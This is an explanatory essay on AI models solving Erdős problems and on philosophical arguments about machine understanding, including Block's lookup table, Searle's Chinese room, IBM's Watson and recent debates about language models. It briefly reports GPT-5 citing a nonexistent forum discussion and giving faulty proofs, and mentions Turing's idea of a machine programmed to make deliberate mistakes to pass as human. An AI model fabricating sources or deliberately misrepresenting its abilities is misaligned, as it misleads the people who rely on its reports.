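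Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had a similar experience with GPT-5 on a question about error-correcting codes. The question is how many lists of links between n points are needed so that, for every group of two or more points, at least one list contains an odd number of the links within the group. For three points, a single list of all three links is enough, because each pair has one link and the whole group has three.

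A standard argument shows that n lists are enough. GPT-5 first gave faulty proofs that roughly n are also necessary, and cited a nonexistent forum discussion in support. When the two men challenged it, it produced an elegant, correct proof that at least n/2, rounded down, are necessary. They then showed that exactly that many are enough.

They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same result almost three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. GPT-5 had cited no source when asked for a proof, but when they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. The identical proof is good evidence of recall, although the false starts are also consistent with a model working towards the argument.

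The dispute over attribution has continued with harder problems. In August 2026, mathematicians complained that two of OpenAI's newest results used published ideas without proper citation, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

A formal proof checker can't determine whether a proof is original or whether it solves the problem Erdős had in mind. In Lean, the most widely used system for AI proofs, a mathematician or a model writes the statement and the proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows. A copied proof and an original one can be identical, and the program will accept both. It also checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given, so it could have accepted many of the 50 correct but meaningless answers.

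### Two problems with no known earlier solution

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, checked the proof formally. KoishiChan, the forum user who had corrected the Christmas claim, then looked for an earlier solution and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof, describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI system is recognized to have solved autonomously with no known earlier solution, but says that one may exist.

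Barreto, who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, stresses there that the solution still closely follows earlier human arguments. It appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Adapting a known method to a question with no known earlier answer is more than retrieval, though a specialist might have done it in an afternoon.

Problem 1051 is a stronger case. Take an increasing sequence of whole numbers that grows about as fast as repeated squaring, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. (The exact condition is that the 2ⁿ-th root of the nth term eventually stays above some fixed number greater than 1.) Multiply each term by the next, and add up the reciprocals:

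1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

The problem is to decide whether this sum must be irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Aletheia proved that it must be. Suppose the sum were a fraction p/q. Let P be the product of the first n terms of the sequence, and let R be the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onward. The denominators of all the earlier fractions divide P, so q × P × R is a positive whole number and therefore at least 1.

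Aletheia then showed that, if the sum is a fraction, the nth term must grow roughly like L^(2ⁿ) for some number L greater than 1. Then P grows roughly like L^(2·2ⁿ), while R shrinks like 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). Their product shrinks towards zero, so q × P × R eventually falls below 1. This contradiction proves that the sum is irrational.

The argument uses classical ingredients, and other mathematicians had settled closely related questions, but the DeepMind team found no earlier human argument that had obviously inspired it. They tentatively describe it as an early example of an AI solving a "slightly non-trivial" open problem by itself. Mathematicians working with AI later extended the result into a research paper.

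These early results come from the easier end of Bloom's list. Bloom wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the results had led some people to assume, wrongly, that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and that nobody had tried to solve them. Mathematicians have studied many of the problems for decades, including the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model had just settled when Bloom wrote.

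### What the wiki counts

Tao started a public wiki to track AI work on the problems. The wiki is no longer updated, and its data run to 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted its entries by category.

| Category | Problems | Records | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | Little human involvement; no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | Little human involvement; comparable literature found afterwards |
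| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | Little human involvement; comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI helped look for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | Someone put a result into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

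The first column of figures counts each problem once within a category. The second counts rows in the wiki's tables, so a problem with two entries in a category adds two. Both columns include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so neither is a count of successes. The columns also have no meaningful total, because one problem can appear in several categories. Nobody recorded how many attempts produced no result.

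The first two rows give a rough idea of how often a solution that seems new turns out to have a precedent. If no problem appears in both rows, people later found comparable literature for 24 of 81 problems, or 30%. In the DeepMind study, the share was three of eight. Both figures could still rise, because an entry can leave the standalone category whenever someone finds an older paper.

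## The lookup table and the Chinese room

In the Erdős cases, people asked how a machine had reached a correct answer before deciding how much credit it deserved. Some philosophers and computer scientists have held that a machine thinks if it can answer sensibly on any subject for as long as anyone questions it, and that how it gets its answers doesn't matter. Two famous thought experiments are arguments against this view. In one, a machine finds all its replies in an enormous table. In the other, a man in a locked room answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language.

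### Turing's game

The debate usually starts from a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people know today, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

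In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine in the game would be programmed to make mistakes, because its accuracy at arithmetic would otherwise give it away. The pause matters too, since an instant answer would also suggest a machine.

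Turing also answered the objection that machines originate nothing. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that people cannot be sure their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He added that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to say that the observer created the surprise, and answered that this is just as true when a person or a book surprises someone. That reply is weak, because an encyclopedia can surprise its readers even though it does not think.

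His next point is better. He thought people doubt that machines can surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would add nothing. But someone who has just learned the short rule for the domino puzzle still has to work out the number for a 3×80 board. A machine that works it out has contributed something, even if a person supplied the rule.

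Turing's passage closest to the problem of recall is about an oral examination. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing pointed out that examiners already use something like his game to discover whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning the writer of a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The writer answers that "a winter's day" means a typical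 one.

A machine that played a recording of the sonnet would fail the first of these questions. The examiner bases each question on the last answer, so the student has to use the poem as well as remember it.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle have a prepared answer for every follow-up too. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes their description of a machine that "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response" to the whole conversation so far. They thought this machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense.

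The philosopher Ned Block worked out the argument in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first improves the view he wants to attack. He leaves out human judges because they can be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, and considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He specifies "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may not want to answer.

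He then describes a machine with that capacity. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up replies in this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the second line. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that match all three lines so far and types out the fourth line of one of them.

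The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Only a finite number of conversations fit into a fixed time, so programmers could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every one.
2. A machine that only looked up these replies would have the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone typed in that time.
3. This machine would have no intelligence.
4. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.
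5. An intelligent being could have the same capacity, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's play looks brilliant until people learn that he is copying.

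Block accepts that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and that its intelligence would be its own rather than its programmers', just as a child's intelligence is the child's own, whatever the parents contributed. In his view, the lookup table is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, and it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers behind it.

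Block doesn't say how much more is needed. He mentions a "richness" of processing that might involve abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits he can't say much beyond that. He also rejects the idea that a mind has to work like a human one. If Martians talked, wrote and made films as well as people do, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently. His argument rules out only one of many ways of producing replies.

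### Why nobody could build it

The table would be far too large to exist. Suppose that a conversation is 1,000 characters long, or about a minute's reading, and that each character is one of 30 symbols. The number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, the universe would have room for one in every 10¹³⁹⁷.

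Most of those strings are gibberish, and the table can be made much smaller. Block describes a version arranged as a tree, which stores one reply for each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree has 30⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷³⁹, branches. If the judge types only ordinary English, the earlier characters make each new one fairly predictable, so by a common estimate it carries only about one bit of information. The tree then still has about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, branches. Block himself estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences of 20 words.

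Copeland uses this to defend Turing. The table would prove that a machine can pass the test without thinking in some possible world, but Turing needed his test to work only in the actual one. Copeland argues that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would fail the test. He also expected a successful machine to need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about half the amount he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and too little to hold Block's table.

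Block replies that he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined a bachelor as a man with an untidy kitchen, imagining one tidy bachelor would be enough to refute the definition, even if such men were rare. Block's reply answers people who define intelligence as good conversation, but it doesn't refute Copeland's defence, because a test can be reliable evidence without being a definition. In the odds calculation for a correct answer, a table that cannot physically exist has a prior probability of practically zero.

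Block also doubts that a machine would need the full table to do as well as most people. People misread questions, get bored and talk past each other, so a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might be enough to match them. He suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Even then, a judge could arrange 28 of those words in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thinks they might postpone it long enough for a machine to do as well as most people.

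How long a conversation must be to rule out a lookup table depends on the questions. Storing answers to the obscure factual questions people are likely to ask takes far less space than storing every conversation. The size of Block's table is therefore no reason to think that a machine worked out who played harmonica on *The Rockford Files*. The size becomes a reason to think a machine is working out its answers when the questions build on one another, as they did in Turing's oral examination. If each of ten questions can take 1,000 forms, and each good answer depends on everything said before, the table must cover 10³⁰ conversations.

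### A table small enough to exist

Any real machine that can hold a long, unpredictable conversation has to reuse its stored material across many different conversations. Addition is a simple example. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers up to 20 digits long would have about 10⁴⁰ entries, but the rules for column addition fit on a card. Both give the same answers, but the table's compiler had to work out every sum in advance, while someone using the card can work out sums that nobody has written down.

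Block called the machine unintelligent because it only looked things up. Compression on this scale removes that reason, but it doesn't show that the compressed machine is intelligent. An adding machine is a very compact substitute for a table of sums, and few people would call it intelligent. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, could respond to any sentence, but its replies became unconvincing when someone set out to test it. Small size is evidence of more than lookup only when the replies also stay good under questioning.

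Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, put this idea to Block at a conference in 1978. His amended definition says that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosion in computation. Block objected that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the machine works inside. He also thought it unclear whether the machine would have to avoid an explosion altogether or only delay it. Human brains might fail the stricter condition, and a cleverly shortened table might meet the looser one.

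In his other objection, Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The computer avoids the explosion because it solves the same equations over and over, but Block says it is calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy. He admits he has only sketched this argument. It is much less persuasive than the table, because the simulation would have to reproduce every step by which the person reached the reply. A reader who thinks those steps are what matter has no obvious reason to deny that the computer goes through them too.

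### A man who follows the rules

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that no program would be enough for understanding, however it worked. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he did not.

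Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass out in response to others, identifying them all only by their shapes. He does not know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them.

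Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Programs work on the shapes of symbols (syntax), and he thinks this is never enough for meaning (semantics). The argument would be the same if the rules included inference, planning or learning. Searle (1990) later explained that he was asking whether a machine could think just by implementing a program, not whether a machine could think at all. He thinks some machines obviously can think, because brains are machines.

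The most common response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system he is part of, including the rules and the stored symbols, does. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

McCarthy, who had helped to propose the lookup table, disagreed. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might if the process met the other conditions for understanding. Searle had said that the system could not understand because it was "just a part of him", but this assumes that a person must be aware of any understanding inside them. Searle is right that good answers alone don't prove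 that the system understands, but his example doesn't prove that it fails to.

Dennett criticized the Chinese room as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that works by directing the reader's imagination. Readers picture a man with some slips of paper and a rule book, and it seems obvious that nothing there could understand a story. A program able to converse like a native speaker would need an immense amount of organized knowledge about the world, the conversation and the other speaker. For a sense of scale, if a large modern language model uses a trillion weights for each token, a man doing one multiplication or addition per second would need about 63,000 years to produce a single token.

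Searle could correctly reply that more rules and more time would still not teach the man Chinese, but the dispute is about the system, and people have no experience of systems like this to support a firm judgement. Block describes a related objection that William Lycan made to one of Block's examples. An observer shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with a person's experience.

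Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols connect to the things they stand for. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man could control the robot's legs without knowing that it had any. Stevan Harnad nevertheless developed the idea in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, which proposes a "Total Turing Test" of everything a person can do, including picking out the objects that words refer to. Harnad thinks this version is immune to Searle's argument, but adds that no such test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

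Searle gives a similar answer to people who suggest simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. The man could do that by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. According to Searle, understanding depends on the physical and chemical powers of the brain, and a program copies only the pattern of the brain's activity. He allows that other materials, such as those in a Martian's brain, might have the same powers, but he does not say which powers matter, so it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a new machine had them.

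Searle counts behaviour as evidence of a mind, but he thinks facts about the mechanism can override it. If a robot behaved just like a person, he says, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as people knew nothing else about it. He thinks people should give up this belief if they learned that a formal program explained everything the robot did.

### Watson

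Both arguments can be applied to a real machine, IBM's Watson, which was built to answer obscure questions. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and won the $1 million prize (*IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle*, Information Today, 2011). According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Watson had no internet connection during the match, so it had to rely on text it had already processed.

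Watson could not simply look up each clue. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, studied 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of thing the answer had to be, such as "city" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Other clues combined facts unlikely to appear together in any one source. One asked for the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. Watson had to identify the four, at the time Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and compare their latitudes.

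Watson first analysed the clue and ran many searches. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, these produced about 200 candidate answers, which quick tests cut to about 100. One clue about a Mozart symphony used the words "this planet", so Earth passed such a test more easily than the moon. Watson then looked for passages that supported each remaining candidate, and more than 100 methods of analysis scored this evidence (IBM Research, 2010). A formula learned from earlier questions combined the scores into a confidence level for each answer, and Watson pressed its buzzer only if the top answer's level was high enough.

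That last step probably made Watson look more knowledgeable than it was. Ferrucci and colleagues consider an ideal system that can answer only 40% of questions correctly but can identify those questions perfectly. It could stay silent on the rest and never give a wrong answer in public. Human contestants also choose which questions to answer, and viewers who see only those questions may easily overestimate how much any player knows.

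In the final round, contestants have to answer even when they are unsure. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto, and the audience gasped (The New Atlantis, 2011). In *The Brains Behind Watson* (MIT Technology Review, 2011), Boris Katz of MIT, who had worked on an earlier question-answering system, said such blunders showed that Watson was incapable of anything like human cognition.

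The mistake is weaker evidence than that. Darwinian Conservatism (2015), a blog on politics and biology, notes that Watson gave Toronto a confidence of only 14%, with Chicago second at 11%, and displayed question marks after its answer to mark it as a guess. Still, Watson apparently treated "U.S. Cities" as one more piece of evidence, whereas a person would treat it as a requirement and rule out Toronto. That design was sensible for a show with many punning category titles, but it could produce an answer that no well-informed person would consider.

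Searle responded to the match in a *Wall Street Journal* article headed "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Its main argument, which Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, is the Chinese room argument applied to Watson. Searle argued that Watson had symbols and rules for manipulating them, but no way to get from symbols to meanings, so it did not know that it had won, that it had played, or that the words in the clues referred to anything.

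Whether Watson knew it had won depends partly on what knowing requires. Watson's betting strategies would have needed the scores, so part of the system could have known it was ahead in the limited sense of having that information and using it to choose a bet. Searle meant more than this by "knowing". Nothing in the published design suggests that Watson had any idea what a quiz is or why anyone would want to win one, so his conclusion about Watson is plausible even to someone who rejects the Chinese room argument.

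Jennings was more generous. In a passage quoted by Darwinian Conservatism, he wrote that when he played, his brain seemed to be doing "more or less the same thing" as Watson: finding possible answers, checking them against the clue and buzzing when sure enough. He could describe what playing felt like, but he couldn't see how his brain retrieved the answers. An interviewee in Scientific American also saw parallels, especially in how Watson handled uncertainty, and thought they arose because Watson and people were solving a similar problem, not because they had a similar design. David Ferrucci, who led the team, had no stake in whether Watson worked like a human brain. "My goal was to simply solve a task," he told Discover for *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*.

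Watson differed from Block's lookup table because it generated candidate answers to clues it had never seen and weighed the evidence for them. In a case like North Korea, it also combined facts. Most of this was search, with a little reasoning in some of the harder clues. Block's argument makes these details relevant, but it doesn't settle whether Watson's processing was rich enough, because Block never says how rich it must be. *Jeopardy!* couldn't settle this either, because it never asks contestants to explain an answer or defend it against an objection, whereas Turing's examiner did.

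The details of a program make no difference to Searle's argument, which applies equally to Watson, ELIZA and any other program, present or future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes its wider target as functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on the material that plays them. If Searle is right, a program that derives the rule for the domino puzzle understands the puzzle no better than one that copies 153 from a web page, even though only the first has worked something out.

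## What understanding would require of a language model

Since 2020, philosophers and linguists have argued about what language models learn from, how they work inside and what they can do. They have not come close to agreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

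### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning connects form with something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding e means working out i, as when someone who hears "Open the window!" works out that the speaker wants a particular window open. A model's training text contains expressions but no intentions, so it supplies only half of each pair.

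They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. A may accept this reply, but only because she assumes that somebody meant something by it. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

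The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and three co-authors, expresses the same idea. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and a stochastic parrot joins pieces of language according to how they usually go together.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The evidence at the time supported them. When they told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and criticize a design for a catapult. The bear advice is weak evidence against the prediction because the web is full of such advice, whereas the octopus had only ever heard two people chatting. Useful comments on a catapult that nobody has described before are better evidence.

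Bender and Koller could answer that today's systems have learned from more than form. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures or other information. Developers now also train many models on images and reward them when a program confirms an answer. Read strictly, the argument therefore applies to few of the systems people use.

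Plain text may contain more information about meaning than Bender and Koller's argument allows. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub and then has to run one. They say it could not, because code alone does not show what a program does with its inputs. But they concede that real code often includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognize these would have partial access to meaning. Ordinary writing has something similar, since people often write down what they did and what happened next.

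Another reply is that people can talk about things they have never come across. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student who sends the same words in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof of incompleteness. Luke's message is still about Peano, which is why it is false, while the ants' tracks are not about anyone.

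Luke has no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, so neither experience nor the ability to identify Peano can explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in explaining it by history: Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can talk about elms by relying on people who can tell them apart. The names in a model's training text have the same history, so whether the model's own words refer to anything depends on whether it belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open.

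Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's outputs mean anything, because they think a speaker needs intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it with the animal in mind, while everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. They argue that what she said is false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. In their view, a model has no such intention, so nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about. They extend the argument to all words, since any word could have had another meaning. They accept that a speaker can sometimes rely on others for a word's meaning, as when Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the original speaker meant, but they think such cases are rare.

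This argument depends on what counts as an intention. Sita's intention connects the word with one of two concepts and guides what she says next, about wings or about cricket. If a model has an internal state that separates the two kinds of bat and guides its next words in the same way, that state does much of what Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it is an intention, but they would then need to say what it lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

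*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) questions whether meaning depends on reference. On this view, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. For example, nobody has seen or touched a prime number, but someone who knows how primes relate to division and to other numbers knows what the term means. A model can learn such relations from text.

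The view works less well for "water". Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants would connect their word "water" with rain, rivers and thirst as people on Earth do, yet they would be talking about another substance. History can account for that difference, but relations between words can't. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that a theory of meaning based on inference still needs some connection with the world.

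The reply from history is the strongest of these, but it shows very little about understanding, because Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about his work. Likewise, the octopus needed to know what ropes do when someone pulls on them, as well as being able to refer to them.

### Seeing how facts fit together

Luke lacks what philosophers who study knowledge call understanding. A person can know many facts about a subject and still understand little of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together several accounts of the difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections". For Jonathan Kvanvig, it means grasping how pieces of information explain one another and how their concepts are related. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt emphasize what this grasp lets a person do, such as deal with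 an unfamiliar case or work out what would happen if something were different.

The domino puzzle illustrates the difference. Someone may have memorized that a 3×8 board has 153 coverings, but that number doesn't help them if the board is one column longer. A person who understands the puzzle can quickly see that a 3×9 board can't be covered, because it has 27 squares and each domino covers two.

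Storing more answers would help only if they included the one for the 3×9 board. A list of answers doesn't show why each one is right, so someone who has only the list can't tell which answers would change, or how, if the question changed. Someone could also memorize the explanation ("because 27 is odd") without understanding it. A correct answer to a single "what if" question can therefore mislead an examiner, but answering a long series of them from memory would soon require a table too large to build, as Block's was.

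Beckmann and Queloz look for such connections inside language models and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects many descriptions of one thing, perhaps in several languages, to a single internal representation that it uses in its answers. One model had such a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it links these representations in ways that match the facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. A model with this understanding can also follow changes, as one trained on the board game Othello followed the discs on the board.

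Principled understanding means having a rule that connects many facts and produces new ones. A small model achieved this when it went from memorizing sums to using a general method for addition on a circle, like adding hours on a clock. In the domino puzzle, knowing the short rule for boards of any even length could count as principled understanding, but only recalling the answer 153 would not.

State-of-the-world understanding may sound too much like recall. If a link between "Marie Curie" and "physicist" is enough, an ordinary database would seem to understand who she was. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that a database entry doesn't connect different descriptions of Curie, whereas the model's link joins two concepts that each already connect different descriptions of the same thing. This difference is real, but models don't always have such links. Some that learned "A is B" could not infer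 "B is A", and the edit that made Rome the capital of Canada carried over poorly to other wordings. A link that works in only one direction is closer to a memorized phrase than to knowledge of how things are.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a model seldom relies on one mechanism. It has room for many, and they work in parallel, so memorized answers, rules of thumb and general methods can all influence the same token. They compare the outcome to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. A model can therefore contain a good method that other mechanisms outweigh. For example, some models have a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content.

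People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain as much as possible, while models have no comparable tendency toward one simple explanation. They conclude that even very good performance cannot show whether a model is applying a principle or combining many tricks, so it does not justify the trust we would give a person who gave the same answers. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa, who led the study of what people expect from models, also treats understanding as having a consistent internal model of the world. He judged that the language models of the time had inadequate world models.

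The contrast with people may be exaggerated. People rarely look for unifying principles when adding up a restaurant bill, and scientists need years of training and plenty of criticism to look for them well. A model that writes a chain of thought can also compare a quick answer with a slower derivation, which may give it some of the control that Beckmann and Queloz find missing. Still, their practical warning applies whenever nobody has examined the model's internal workings, which is usually the case.

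Beckmann and Queloz's account also bears on Kambhampati's complaint that models draw on stored procedures instead of reasoning. They borrow psychologists' distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence. A procedure learned in training can count as crystallized understanding of a principle, even if the model cannot discover a new principle while answering. They judged models to be weaker at such discovery, but that was before a model solved the unit distance problem.

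### Judging by behaviour

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that we can tell whether a model understands without looking inside it, just as we know that our friends have beliefs without scanning their brains. Their argument starts from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. They then reason that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. Answering, they add, is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans, a view they call the "Whole Hog Thesis".

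They treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, not as its definition, just as finding Jones over a corpse with a knife is evidence of murder. Jones could be innocent, but that possibility doesn't make the evidence weak. They say the same about Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus, which at most describe possible cases of good answers without understanding.

Interpretationist philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, tie belief more closely to behaviour. Roughly, they hold that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behaviour. An interpretationist must either accept that Block's table has beliefs or add a condition about how a system works, as Dennett did when he ruled out an explosion in computation. Cappelen and Dever avoid that choice by treating behaviour only as evidence of belief.

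Their case then depends on how good the evidence is. They argue that people detect minds correctly well over 99% of the time, since hardly anyone believes that a refrigerator thinks. Hundreds of millions of people have used the same ability on ChatGPT and judged that it understands them.

That success rate comes from a world in which almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so it may not apply to language models. Similarly, a smoke alarm that has worked perfectly in burning rooms and empty ones may still go off when someone takes a shower. Cappelen and Dever reply in a footnote that people don't seem to rely on outward form, because they readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures of every shape. But an author decides that a fictional creature has a mind, so readers can't be wrong about it, and these cases don't test their accuracy.

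ELIZA is a better test. Cappelen and Dever think that people saw through it quickly, and cite a company vice-president who typed to it without knowing it was a program and soon replied "this is ridiculous". They add that people have had far longer to find out whether ChatGPT is an illusion of the same kind. More time helps, but the number of users helps less than it seems to, because they may all be making the same mistake. A plausible example is the assumption A makes in Bender and Koller's story, where A makes sense of the octopus's replies by assuming that somebody meant them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises a similar worry about explanations. People take a fluent explanation as a sign that the speaker grasps the causes, which will mislead them if a system can explain fluently without grasping the causes.

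Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about the mistakes of sceptics. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just dyed linen and cotton. Similarly, a model predicts the next word, but it doesn't follow that this is all it does. Odd mistakes don't prove that a model has no mind either, because children often make things up and give irrelevant answers.

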